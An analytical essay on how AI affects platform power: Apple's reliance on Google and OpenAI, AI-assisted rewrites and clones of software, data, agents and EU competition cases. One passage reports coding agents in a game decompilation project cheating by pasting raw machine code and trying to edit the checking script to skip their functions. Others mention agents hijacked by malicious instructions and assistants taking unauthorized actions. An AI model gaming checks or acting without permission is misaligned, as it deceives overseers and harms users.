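OpenAI's dealings with Apple show that a supplier can demand little when the platform controls the interface. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* says that the extension is off until customers enable it, and that Siri asks before sharing any information. In a test version of the new Siri app, users could choose ChatGPT for a conversation, but the app went back to Siri when they closed and reopened it. 9to5Mac found no way to make ChatGPT the default, and could not tell whether the switch back was a bug. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering legal action over claims that Apple had not promoted OpenAI's products enough.

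Apple sued first, alleging in a complaint of July 10 that OpenAI used Apple's trade secrets to develop its own devices (Eadicicco and Gold, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI of using stolen trade secrets*). The defendants include OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, who used to run iPhone product design, and Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer. Apple says that Liu downloaded dozens of confidential files and that Tan told job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* adds that Apple doesn't object to OpenAI hiring its staff as such, although more than 400 have moved there.

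OpenAI denies wrongdoing and countersued on November 27. It alleges that an employee who returned to Apple took more than 100 confidential OpenAI files, and that Apple pressured manufacturers not to work with a competitor. One supplier moved its work for OpenAI to overnight hours, which raised OpenAI's costs, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026). Apple denies OpenAI's claims. The trial is due to begin on July 19, 2027, and neither side has proved its allegations.

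Whoever wins, the case has made it much harder for Apple to use OpenAI, one of the few possible replacements for Google. The two companies could still do business, since companies often sue their suppliers, and ChatGPT remained in Siri after the suit. But Apple would take a risk by giving a central role to a company whose planned devices may compete with the iPhone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told reporters in late 2025 that he saw Apple as OpenAI's main long-term rival. Google also competes with Apple in phones, so Apple has to choose largely among suppliers that compete for its customers.

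### How close the alternatives are

Apple said in January 2026 that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's models. Apple has not announced a change of supplier. The difference in capability is probably too small to fully justify switching, and switching is probably somewhat harder than the word "replaceable" suggests.

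Falling prices help Apple whichever supplier it uses. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Starting in January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. This 750-fold drop is far larger than the average rate would produce. At the average rate, a model as good as the one Apple licensed in January 2026 should cost less than a tenth as much by early 2027.

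This limits what Google can charge Apple for the model it already uses, but not what Google can charge for the newest model if customers have come to expect it. Business customers in the study by Demirer and colleagues also preferred newer models.

Open-weight models are the alternative that no supplier can withdraw. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they had trailed the best models by about three months on average. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a more worrying gap in security. Agents built on the most secure model it tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. That could rule a model out for an assistant that reads people's email, however well it scored on other tests. Both results predate the models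 of 2026, and Amazon's Ergo shows that a gap remained in December 2026, at least on Amazon's own programming test.

The gap between the models on sale seems to have narrowed during 2026, as Meta's rise suggests. But these models have probably fallen further behind the ones developers keep to themselves, judging by Anthropic's unreleased models. If developers don't sell their best models, Apple can't switch to them, so a ranking of released models will overstate how much choice Apple has.

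### The tasks for which the gap matters

Apple's own tests suggest that the strongest model, Cloud Pro, adds little to most requests. Graders were about 10 percent more satisfied overall with its answers to text requests than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers. For mathematics and for understanding images, the improvement was 14 percent. The improvement between generations was much larger. In side-by-side comparisons, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text requests and preferred the older model on 8.7 percent.

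Some of that jump came from Google, but Apple also trained on a larger scale and improved its model design, and it doesn't separate the effects. The figures are Apple's own and come from its own graders. They still fit the general picture that answering a question about a friend's message doesn't require the best model.

Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks because errors add up. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, few people would notice the difference on a single step. But if a task takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils it, the first model succeeds about 82 percent of the time and the second about 54 percent. An agent that books a trip, pays for it and changes the user's calendar might easily need 20 steps.

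Siri AI does little of this so far. In *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, Herrera (2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, called it "primarily request-based today" when an analyst asked about agents such as Meta's Muse. Reviews were mixed, Herrera adds, and Siri lagged well behind the leading chatbots and personal agents. Subramanya had described Cloud Pro as similar in quality to Google's frontier models, so a good model evidently isn't enough. Apple's caution about what an agent may do probably explains part of why Siri lags. Apple can be relaxed about its supplier while Siri mostly answers requests, but it will have much less leeway if people start to buy phones for what an agent can do on them.

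### What dependence costs

Apple expects to keep 45 to 46 percent of its revenue after production costs in the last quarter of 2026, down from 47.9 percent in the previous quarter. About one percentage point of the earlier figure came from tariff refunds. Apple attributes most of the remaining decline to the price of memory chips and an unspecified part to Siri AI.

Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, including simple ones that don't use the new features. If a billion a day went to servers, the Siri part of the bill would be roughly $365 million a year at a tenth of a cent per request, or $7.3 billion at two cents. Agents cost more per request, so better products could raise the bill even as prices fall.

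Apple plans to pass some of this on to its customers. Requests handled on the phone will stay free, but features that use servers will have daily limits, and people will be able to pay for more use, according to TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits*. Customers may be reluctant to pay if Meta and Google offer free agents with generous limits, funded by advertising.

Moving more work onto the phone would reduce the bill and Apple's dependence on Google, but it would require more memory, which is also scarce. Apple (2026) specified in June that its best on-device model needs an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or a similarly powerful device. On iPads and Macs, it needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Ternus called memory prices "unprecedented" and expected them to keep rising, so Apple would depend somewhat less on Google but more on memory makers.

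An outage at Google Cloud would do limited damage to the current Siri. Complex requests would fail, or Apple could send them to its own, somewhat weaker model, and features that run on the phone would keep working. Apple is also better protected than companies that use a model through its developer's API and can't choose when that API changes. Apple decides which software runs on its part of Google's cloud, so it can presumably keep an old model until a new one is ready.

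Google's own priorities are the larger risk. *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (Olson, 2026) warns that the deal gives a competitor leverage. Google wants people to use its Gemini assistant and Android phones, and it has to divide limited computing capacity between its own products and customers such as Anthropic. Unless the contract prevents it, giving Android its newest model six months before Apple might be enough to put Apple at a disadvantage.

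One good reply is that Google would lose a prestigious customer by treating Apple badly, and might also endanger the search agreement, which is worth far more to both companies than $1 billion a year. Another is that Apple has a record of learning from partners and then doing the work itself, as Kahn and Nolan note it did with chips. They also note that Apple never built a search engine and grew anyway. But search cost Apple nothing and its rivals' phones had the same search engine, so a better product from Google didn't draw people away from the iPhone, whereas a better agent on Android could.

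### Signs that Apple has lost bargaining power

The fee alone would be a poor indicator, because it could rise just from heavier use. Several other changes would be more informative:

- Google's newest models reach Android well before they reach Siri, and the delay grows.
- Apple pays more for the same quality while market prices for that quality keep falling.
- Google gets something that Apple has so far withheld, such as its name in Siri, a preinstalled Gemini app or a share of purchases made through Siri. Kahn and Nolan thought in January that the last two were possible.
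- Apple's next generation of models depends on Google for more than this one does, for example because Cloud Pro handles a growing share of requests.
- Apple tries to bring in a second supplier for its hardest tasks and can't find one that accepts its privacy conditions.

Evidence that Apple can change suppliers freely would include a Cloud Pro model running in Apple's own data centers, or a public version of the hidden code that lets customers choose the model behind Siri. In March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let services other than ChatGPT into Siri, but Apple left the plan out of its June presentation. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* suggests an announcement would have been awkward while Apple was telling European regulators that such access was unsafe.

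A problem would show up last in iPhone sales, because people keep a phone for years. Sales set a record for the September quarter in 2026, but Siri AI had only just come out. Munster, who estimated the value of the Google deal, considers personal agents the biggest risk to Apple. If Munster is right, the first people to leave would be those who use an agent every day and find that it works better on another company's device. Apple could lose them even if its contract with Google stayed the same.

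## Whether advanced AI can reproduce what platforms own

The number of customers Apple would lose to a better agent depends partly on what else the iPhone offers that rivals can't. The same goes for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, because Teece's argument favors the owners of such assets only while the assets stay scarce. AI became good at copying software in 2026, but a platform's data, user base and warehouses are much harder to reproduce.

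### Software

Bun is a tool that programmers use to run and package JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the method. One copy of Claude rewrote each file, and two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning. The new version had to pass the old version's tests, which make more than a million checks. Nineteen things that used to work still broke, and Sumner's team has since fixed them.

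Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but outsiders can look at the result. The programmer Simon Willison searched an ordinary installation of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files in it.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, did much the same with the software that runs its Copilot agent. It moved more than 800,000 lines to Rust in 128 batches while continuing to release new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use with the rewrite, but that people also reviewed the code.

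Both teams owned the program they were rewriting, so they had its source code and tests, which a rival would not have. The two projects show that producing code has become cheap, but not whether a rival could take over the product.

People who rebuild video games have only the finished program to work from, which is about where a rival would start. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the source code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. In October 2026 another developer, Brandon Thomas, released free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, and soon added versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

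| Project | Starting point | Time and AI cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Own source code and tests | 11 days; about $165,000 at public prices | In use |
| GitHub's Copilot software | Own source code and tests | About 14.5 weeks; $120,000 in press reports | In use |
| Modern Warfare 2 | Finished game | Three months; $200,000–250,000 at public prices, or about €1,200 in subscriptions | 99% of functions rebuilt, 83% identical to the original |
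| Adobe and Office clones | Finished programs | A few months for the Adobe set | Unfinished, with serious bugs |

### Why an automatic check makes copying easier

Heumann threw away the first month's work. The agents had written readable code that did the wrong things, and the reviewing agent let the mistakes through, partly because the other agents' comments justified them. Heumann then switched to the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) that the game's makers had used. A script compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte, and passed or failed it.

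The agents responded by cheating. Some pasted in raw machine instructions, and others tried to edit the script so that it skipped their function. Once Heumann blocked this, even cheap models that had produced "extremely bad results" became useful.

Suppose a model gets a function right one time in five. If there is a reliable way to check its work, it can keep trying until it passes, which takes five attempts on average and no more than 20 about 99 percent of the time. Without the check, four out of five functions are wrong and nobody knows which. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that misunderstands a function may fail at it every time. Heumann gave up on exact matches for about 16 percent of the game's functions, though he thinks they behave correctly.

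The same logic explains why rebuilt games appeared before good copies of office software. Volunteers used to need years to rebuild a game. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* reports that by October AI had sped this up so much that the site tracking their progress closed its public rankings. But nobody has a complete list of what Photoshop should do in every situation, so a clone can pass every test its makers thought of and still damage a user's image.

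A program that matches the original byte for byte passes the strictest check, but it is also the hardest to sell because it is plainly a copy under copyright law. Heumann is keeping the code private for that reason. A competitor needs a program that behaves the same but has different code, so it has to test the program's behavior instead of comparing bytes.

### What a copied program lacks

In Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*, a reviewer found that Thomas's Photoshop clone could do almost everything they needed, with menus so similar that there was nothing to relearn. Free programs such as GIMP and LibreOffice have existed for many years, but many people kept paying Adobe and Microsoft, partly to avoid learning a different layout. AI now makes it easy to build alternatives that don't require this relearning.

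The clone also couldn't open Photoshop's own files, and users reported that it deleted images. Hardwareluxx's *Nach KI-Spiele- und Adobe-Klonen* adds that a familiar interface doesn't replace cloud services or the routines a workplace has built around a program. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, mentions plug-ins and the accurate colors that agencies depend on. By mid-November the project had a growing backlog of reported problems, and its team had released an AI tool to work through them, according to finanzen.at's *Nach den Adobe-Klonen* (2026). If agents can maintain a program for years without people, companies could come to trust a clone. The evidence so far covers only writing programs quickly, which is easier than maintaining them.

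The law may protect platforms' software more than the code itself does. Thomas's team describes its programs as clean-room versions. In a traditional clean room, one group writes down what a program does, and another group that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies imitated a key part of IBM's personal computer this way in 1984. It is unclear whether an AI system that has just taken a program apart can count as the second group. In 1995, a US appeals court allowed a competitor to copy the menus of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, which helps Thomas. But Adobe holds thousands of patents, and writing the code independently is no defense against a patent. EdexLive's *AI tools spark revolution* suggests that such work may not breach the American law against breaking digital locks, though this will remain uncertain until a court rules.

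Mint's *Adobe, Microsoft… who's next?* contrasts Thomas's few months of work with the $4.3 billion that Adobe spent on research and development in a year. The comparison is unfair to Adobe, because Thomas copied features that others had paid to invent. But if every invention is copied and the copy is free, inventing becomes less profitable. VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026) reports that one game studio has already canceled a public test of an unfinished game for fear that someone would clone it and sell the clone first.

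A company can protect its software better by keeping part of it on its own servers. The security firm Intezer had AI agents rebuild Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. According to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026), the part that runs on users' computers contains more than 500,000 functions, and the rebuilt version worked well enough for Intezer to add a feature. The rest of Slack runs on Salesforce's servers, where nobody can download it, so the agents wrote a substitute by watching the traffic between the two parts and reading Slack's documentation.

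Intezer thus had a working version of Slack, but without colleagues or past conversations. Most of what Amazon, Meta and Salesforce sell also depends on things that a copy of the software would lack, such as users and their data. The companies most exposed to copying are those whose customers pay mainly for a program on their own computer, which includes much of Adobe's business and part of Microsoft's.

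### Behavioral data

Platforms record what people search for, click on, watch and buy. They use these records to train systems that predict what people in general will do, such as which advertisement will sell the most shoes, and to serve individuals, for instance by remembering a customer's shoe size. A rival can find substitutes for the training data, but a particular person's records exist only on the platforms that person has used.

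For predictions about people in general, the value of extra data shrinks quickly. Suppose one in 100 people who see an advertisement click on it. The typical error in estimating that rate from n views is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate, here 0.01. After 10,000 views the error is about a tenth of the rate, and after a million views it is about a hundredth. A company with 100 times as much data makes estimates only ten times as precise, and the advertiser may not notice the difference. With only 100 views, though, the error is as large as the rate itself. Amazon's and Meta's records are therefore worth most for unusual combinations, such as trail shoes for people with very wide feet in a small town, where a rival may have seen almost nobody.

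A strong model can make up for some missing customer data with general knowledge. It has been trained on thousands of shoe reviews and can ask a runner buying shoes questions. But it can't learn from text how people behave when they don't think they are being questioned. Meta can show two advertisements to random groups and see who buys, an experiment that a model without users can't run. However, AI developers are gaining users, and every purchase through their agents adds to their own records. Old records may also lose value if agents do most of the shopping, because data on how people scroll and click is of little use for predicting how an agent chooses.

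The discussion site Reddit holds a different sort of behavioral data, which is what people write to each other. Anyone can read most of it, but Reddit charges AI developers to use it, and Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay about $60 million a year. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Reddit based its claims on contract and trespass instead of copyright because its users own what they write. That October it also sued Perplexity and three data companies, alleging that they had taken Reddit's posts from Google's search results. Neither case had reached trial by the end of 2025.

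Even a complete victory for a platform would do little to hold back a frontier developer. A fee of $60 million is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its 2026 rate, but it would be a serious obstacle for a start-up or a university. Such licensing earns money for the platform and protects the developers that can afford it from those that can't. It also works only for new posts, because developers can't easily remove old ones from models they have already trained.

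### Personal context

No model, however capable, can deduce which shoes a friend recommended last Tuesday without being given access to the message. Personal context is therefore the asset that AI is least able to reproduce through better reasoning. But it is also a small amount of data, and the user can usually see all of it, so a rival could obtain it with permission and a technical means of access.

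A platform can restrict outside apps' access to data even when the user's permission stays the same. In May 2025, Slack changed its terms to bar outside apps from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. It also limited apps sold commercially outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a conversation's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need about 463 days to copy 10 million messages. This is a problem for companies such as Glean, whose search tool builds its own index of a customer's documents. Slack has since offered outside AI systems a way to search messages live, without keeping them.

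Salesforce presented the change as a safeguard for customers' data, but it also sells its own AI agents, which work inside Slack. It probably wanted both to protect the data and to favor its own agents, as with Amazon's block on Muse. Still, customers might reasonably expect to choose which AI reads the messages their employees wrote. They can still write their own software to fetch the messages, because the strict limit doesn't apply to apps a company builds for itself.

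### Agents that carry data between closed services

Oxford researchers Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that restrictions like Slack's will stop working. A walled garden is a service that keeps its users' data and contacts inside. They say companies rarely connect their services because engineers have to write and maintain a separate connection for each pair, and because a dominant platform gains by making it hard to leave.

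AI agents make it easier to switch platforms or use several at once. A language model can match the fields in one service's records to those in another's and write the code that converts them, so a connection costs very little to build. If the platform offers no connection, a good enough agent can open the ordinary web page and do whatever a person could do there. Marro and Torr call this universal interoperability. It would let a user move their order history to a new shop, or use two messaging services without losing contacts on either.

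In WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites, the best score rose from 8.87 percent in March 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 percent for people. But the test uses imitation websites that don't try to keep agents out, whereas real platforms do, both in court and by technical means. For example, Cloudflare, which protects many websites, leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of useless text.

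Marro and Torr take the objections seriously, and some of them are strong:

- **Security.** An agent that logs in to someone's email, workplace and bank is a better target than any one of those accounts.
- **Silent errors.** An agent may match the wrong fields or leave some out. If it copies 2,000 contacts and gets half a percent wrong, ten phone numbers are wrong and the user doesn't know which. Reading every record back and comparing it with the original would catch most of this, for the same reason that Heumann's script worked.
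- **Lost income.** Marro and Torr accept that platforms may need to charge agents that ignore their advertisements.

Consent is harder, because much of what a person can see on a platform belongs to other people. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed a Facebook quiz app that collected data on as many as 87 million people, mostly their friends. Facebook's rules at the time allowed apps to request friends' data. An agent that moves someone's whole message history to a new service does something similar on a smaller scale, and the friends may never know. Moving one's own purchases and running routes doesn't raise this problem.

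An agent also can't export information the user never sees. It can export the runner's Amazon orders, but not Amazon's prediction of what the runner will want next. The new shop has to learn to predict that itself, though this may not take long with the full order history and a good model.

For safety, Marro and Torr propose giving each agent a signed document that lists what it may open and how often. Software would check every action against the document and could undo mistakes. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to run such checks quickly without constantly interrupting the user. A platform could adopt the proposal and still write narrow permissions, so it would not settle the dispute over access.

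### A new store of personal context

An agent can gather someone's messages, purchases and calendar from five closed services into one place. If Meta or OpenAI stores the agent's memory, users may have swapped five moderate switching costs for one large one, as Marro and Torr concede. The problem could be worse at work, and Narayanan and Kapur expect it to be for agents that learn how a whole company operates.

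However, users can also use the same technology to switch agents. If an agent's memory is a few pages of text, its user can ask for a copy and give it to another agent in a minute. Switching is harder when the agent's usefulness comes from thousands of small corrections that no summary captures, or when the developer has trained a model on that one person. It is harder still if the developer refuses to hand over the notes or bars competing agents from reading them. Developers could do all of this, and they have the same commercial reason to do it as the platforms.

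OpenClaw avoids this by leaving the memory with the user, but it takes some skill to set up, and most people keep the default. Platforms will most likely lose their exclusive hold on personal context, while a few agent owners gain a broader one. Meta could both lose and gain, since it owns WhatsApp and Muse. Apple has more to lose, because the iPhone's index of messages and files is valuable only while other companies' agents can't assemble the same thing.

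### Network effects

Anyone with a few weeks and a good coding agent can build an app that looks like WhatsApp, but users wouldn't find their friends on it. When Meta launched Threads, its competitor to Twitter, in July 2023, 100 million people signed up in five days, mainly because they could bring over their Instagram accounts and the people they followed. Few other companies could have attempted such a launch. Usage then fell sharply, so an existing network doesn't guarantee that people stay.

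Suppose someone has 100 friends on WhatsApp and values being able to reach each of them at $1 a month. If only five of those friends use a new app, it would have to be $95 a month better in other ways to make up for losing the rest. If an AI agent can pass messages between the two apps, and reaching a friend through the agent is worth 90 percent as much, the person gets $5 a month from the friends on the new app and $85.50 from the other 95. The new app then has to be only $9.50 a month better.

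An AI agent can relay a person's WhatsApp messages only as long as Meta allows it, because the person still needs an account, which Meta can close. Friends may also dislike having a machine in the middle of a private conversation, and groups and calls are harder to relay than text. Agents would make it easier to leave WhatsApp before most friends do, but WhatsApp would keep those friends until they moved too.

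Marketplaces look more vulnerable than social networks, because an agent that checks 100 small shops in a few seconds can offer much the same range as Amazon. Amazon would still have the advantage of its reviews and of shoppers' confidence that it will take back a bad pair of shoes. Feeds of videos by strangers fall in between, since viewers who don't know the people on the screen might be content with AI-made videos. Meta earns more from such feeds than from private messages, so losing those viewers could hurt it even if nobody left WhatsApp.

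### Physical operations and licenses

AI can imitate the software that plans Amazon's deliveries, but the goods still have to be stored near customers. Amazon has spent decades acquiring sites and hiring staff, and a rival with equally good software would still need land, permits and a few years to catch up. By mid-2025 Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses. Better robots would make it cheaper for rivals to catch up, but Amazon could buy or build them too.

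An AI developer may not need to reproduce any of this. It can send orders to Walmart, to the thousands of shops that use Shopify, or to parcel companies. Amazon itself stores and ships goods for merchants who sell on other websites. If several companies can deliver shoes by Friday, an AI agent can make them compete, and Amazon earns an ordinary margin on delivery. Amazon can charge more where no other company can deliver in time.

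Licenses are an even clearer limit, because governments can refuse to grant them. Facebook had more than two billion users, ample money and good engineers when it announced a digital currency, Libra, in 2019, but central banks and lawmakers objected, and the project sold its assets in early 2022. In India, regulators at first let WhatsApp offer payments to only 20 million of its hundreds of millions of users. They lifted the last cap at the end of 2024, when PhonePe and Google Pay already held most of the market.

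Better AI might shorten the preparation for a banking or pharmacy license, but officials would still decide how quickly to review the application and whether to trust the applicant. The need for approval protects Amazon's pharmacy and Apple's payment business from new AI companies, but it protects Meta very little because selling advertisements doesn't require a license.

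## Whether competition law weakens or protects the platforms

Governments can keep Meta out of banking by refusing it a license. They can also use competition law to make Meta, Apple or Google open a product to rivals. Three disputes in 2025 and 2026 tested this use of competition law for AI. They concerned phone operating systems, chatbots inside WhatsApp, and the payments that make Google the default search engine.

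### What European law requires of a phone

The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on gatekeepers, large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services count and enforces the duties. Under Article 6(7), if a gatekeeper's own service can use a feature of the phone, the gatekeeper must let competing services use it too, free of charge. The Commission doesn't first have to prove that the company abused its power, as it would under ordinary competition law.

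The one exception is that a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures, if it can justify them, to protect the integrity of its system, meaning roughly that the system keeps working as designed. Most of the argument over AI assistants is about what this exception allows.

According to Clubic's *Siri AI bloquée dans l'UE sur iPhone, la Commission européenne s'explique*, the Commission has put the iPhone and iPad operating systems on its list but not the Mac's. As a result, people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone.

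### Why Apple withheld Siri AI

When Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026, it said EU iPhones and iPads would not get it. Apple said the law would require it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" and let that system act without the user's continuing control, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. Apple (2026) said it had designed a safer route, the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same features. It offered to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

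Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI, and that it had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reports that the exemption would have favored a Siri built with Google's technology over every other assistant on the iPhone. The exemption Regnier described is the phased launch Apple proposed. During that period, only Siri would have had full access to people's messages and apps, and users might have been reluctant to start again with another assistant afterward.

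Apple's security objection has some merit, since attackers can trick an assistant into acting for them. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) cites a researcher whose ChatGPT sent emails without explicit permission after being told only to "continue". It also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, though the institute had deliberately weakened the safeguards.

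The objection is less convincing because Mac owners can already let another company's assistant read the screen and control the mouse, and Apple still sells Siri AI there. Apple could answer that phones hold more sensitive data and that more people use them without thinking about security. Those are reasons for stricter conditions, but Apple's plan also gave Siri a head start.

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the matter by video on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple later gave all app developers a way to connect their apps to Siri AI. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* points out that this lets Siri reach other companies' apps but does not help other companies' assistants. According to Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI*, Apple was still negotiating in December and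 had announced no date for the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch.

PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* reports that Apple's European region brings in nearly 27 percent of its sales. That region includes India, the Middle East and Africa, however, and Apple publishes no figure for the EU. Estimates of iPhone sales in the EU would be worth watching, because if Europeans keep buying iPhones without Siri AI about as readily as Americans buy them with it, the assistant does not yet decide which phone people choose.

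### What Google must open on Android

Google could not withhold Gemini from European Android phones in the same way, because Gemini was already on them. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and on July 16 told Google in detail what to build. About 60 percent of EU mobile users have Android phones, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

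Google may require certification for five of the 11 features the order covers and must open the other six to any app whose user agrees, according to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026). The table shows what that would mean if the runner used ChatGPT on an Android phone.

| Step in the errand | Android feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
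| The runner speaks to ChatGPT while the phone is locked | Always-on detection of a wake word | No |
| ChatGPT sees the shoes on the screen | Continuous access to microphone, camera and screen | No |
| It reads the friend's text message about them | Structured links to apps | Yes |
| It orders them by tapping through a shop's app | Screen automation | Yes |
| It checks on the delivery while the runner does something else | Running in the background | No |

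According to Siddiqui's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026), Google warned that giving rival assistants such deep access to Android would bypass safeguards and risk a security catastrophe. The Commission accepted part of this argument by allowing assistants to be certified. Google writes the requirements, and independent certifiers approved by Google can test assistants free of charge. Google can't cancel a certificate they issue, but it can withdraw a certifier's approval. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has evidence of severe harm to users.

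Legal commentators have criticized the compromise both for restricting too much and for opening too much. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that the five restricted features are the ones a competing assistant most needs, since they let it understand what the user is doing and act on it. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" give Google wide discretion over its own competitors. Bologa worries more about the six open features, because users may understand why an assistant asks to hear a conversation without knowing whether it can keep the recording safe.

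Apple can fairly complain of unequal treatment. In an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices to the iPhone, the Commission held that a gatekeeper may not decide which third parties benefit, and that lawmakers had rejected security and data protection as separate justifications. Google has now received a certification scheme that rests largely on security. It also has until August 1, 2027 to comply, and Gemini keeps its better access in the meantime. That is more than a year, not far from the 18 months the Commission refused Apple. However, Gemini was already in use, while Siri AI would have been a new product with an advantage from its first day. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than headphones or watches. If so, Apple might get a certification scheme too, which looks like the most plausible way for Siri AI to reach European iPhones.

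Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, but it still has to publish draft terms by February 1, 2027. The order binds only Google, so a shop such as Amazon could still try to stop an assistant from operating its app, even if Android allows it.

### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Airlines and shops use WhatsApp's business service to exchange messages with customers. AI developers used it to offer their chatbots inside WhatsApp, and OpenAI said that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*). In October 2025 Meta announced that, from January 15, 2026, it would ban general-purpose AI assistants other than its own. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw theirs.

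The European Commission relied on Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. It provisionally concluded that WhatsApp had dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and that Meta had refused access to something it had previously opened to others (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta's earlier decision to allow the chatbots helps the Commission. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that an enforcer generally has to show that rivals can't do without access if a company refused it from the start, but that the threshold can be lower if the company withdraws access it has already given.

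Meta argued that chatbots didn't need WhatsApp and that their traffic strained its systems. In March 2026, it let them back in for a fee and argued that this restored their access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was too high for any competitor to sustain. At five cents a reply, for example, someone who asked ten questions a day would cost the chatbot's owner $15 a month before computing costs, and most people use chatbots for free.

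Meta's claim that developers don't need WhatsApp is stronger for some than for others. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when Meta announced the ban, so its 50 million WhatsApp users were a small part of its business. Luzia, a Spanish assistant that began inside WhatsApp, had much more to lose. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) also quotes Meta's complaint that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. The old terms also let airlines reply to customers' messages for free, but a chatbot sends far more replies than an airline does.

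On June 9, 2026, the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the old terms. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta could face fines of up to 10 percent of its yearly revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

Two national authorities had moved faster than the Commission. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy in December 2025, about three weeks before the ban took effect. Kirkwood reports that Brazil's authority also secured an exemption for Brazilian users, and that a complainant in the EU case cited both countries as evidence that the Commission was slow.

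### Google's payments for default search

The American case against Google began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, as a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying phone and browser makers to make it the default. US antitrust law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product but not to protect it by shutting rivals out. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, roughly a sixth of what Apple now earns from services in a year. Google argues that it won its users by being better. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its appeal: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".

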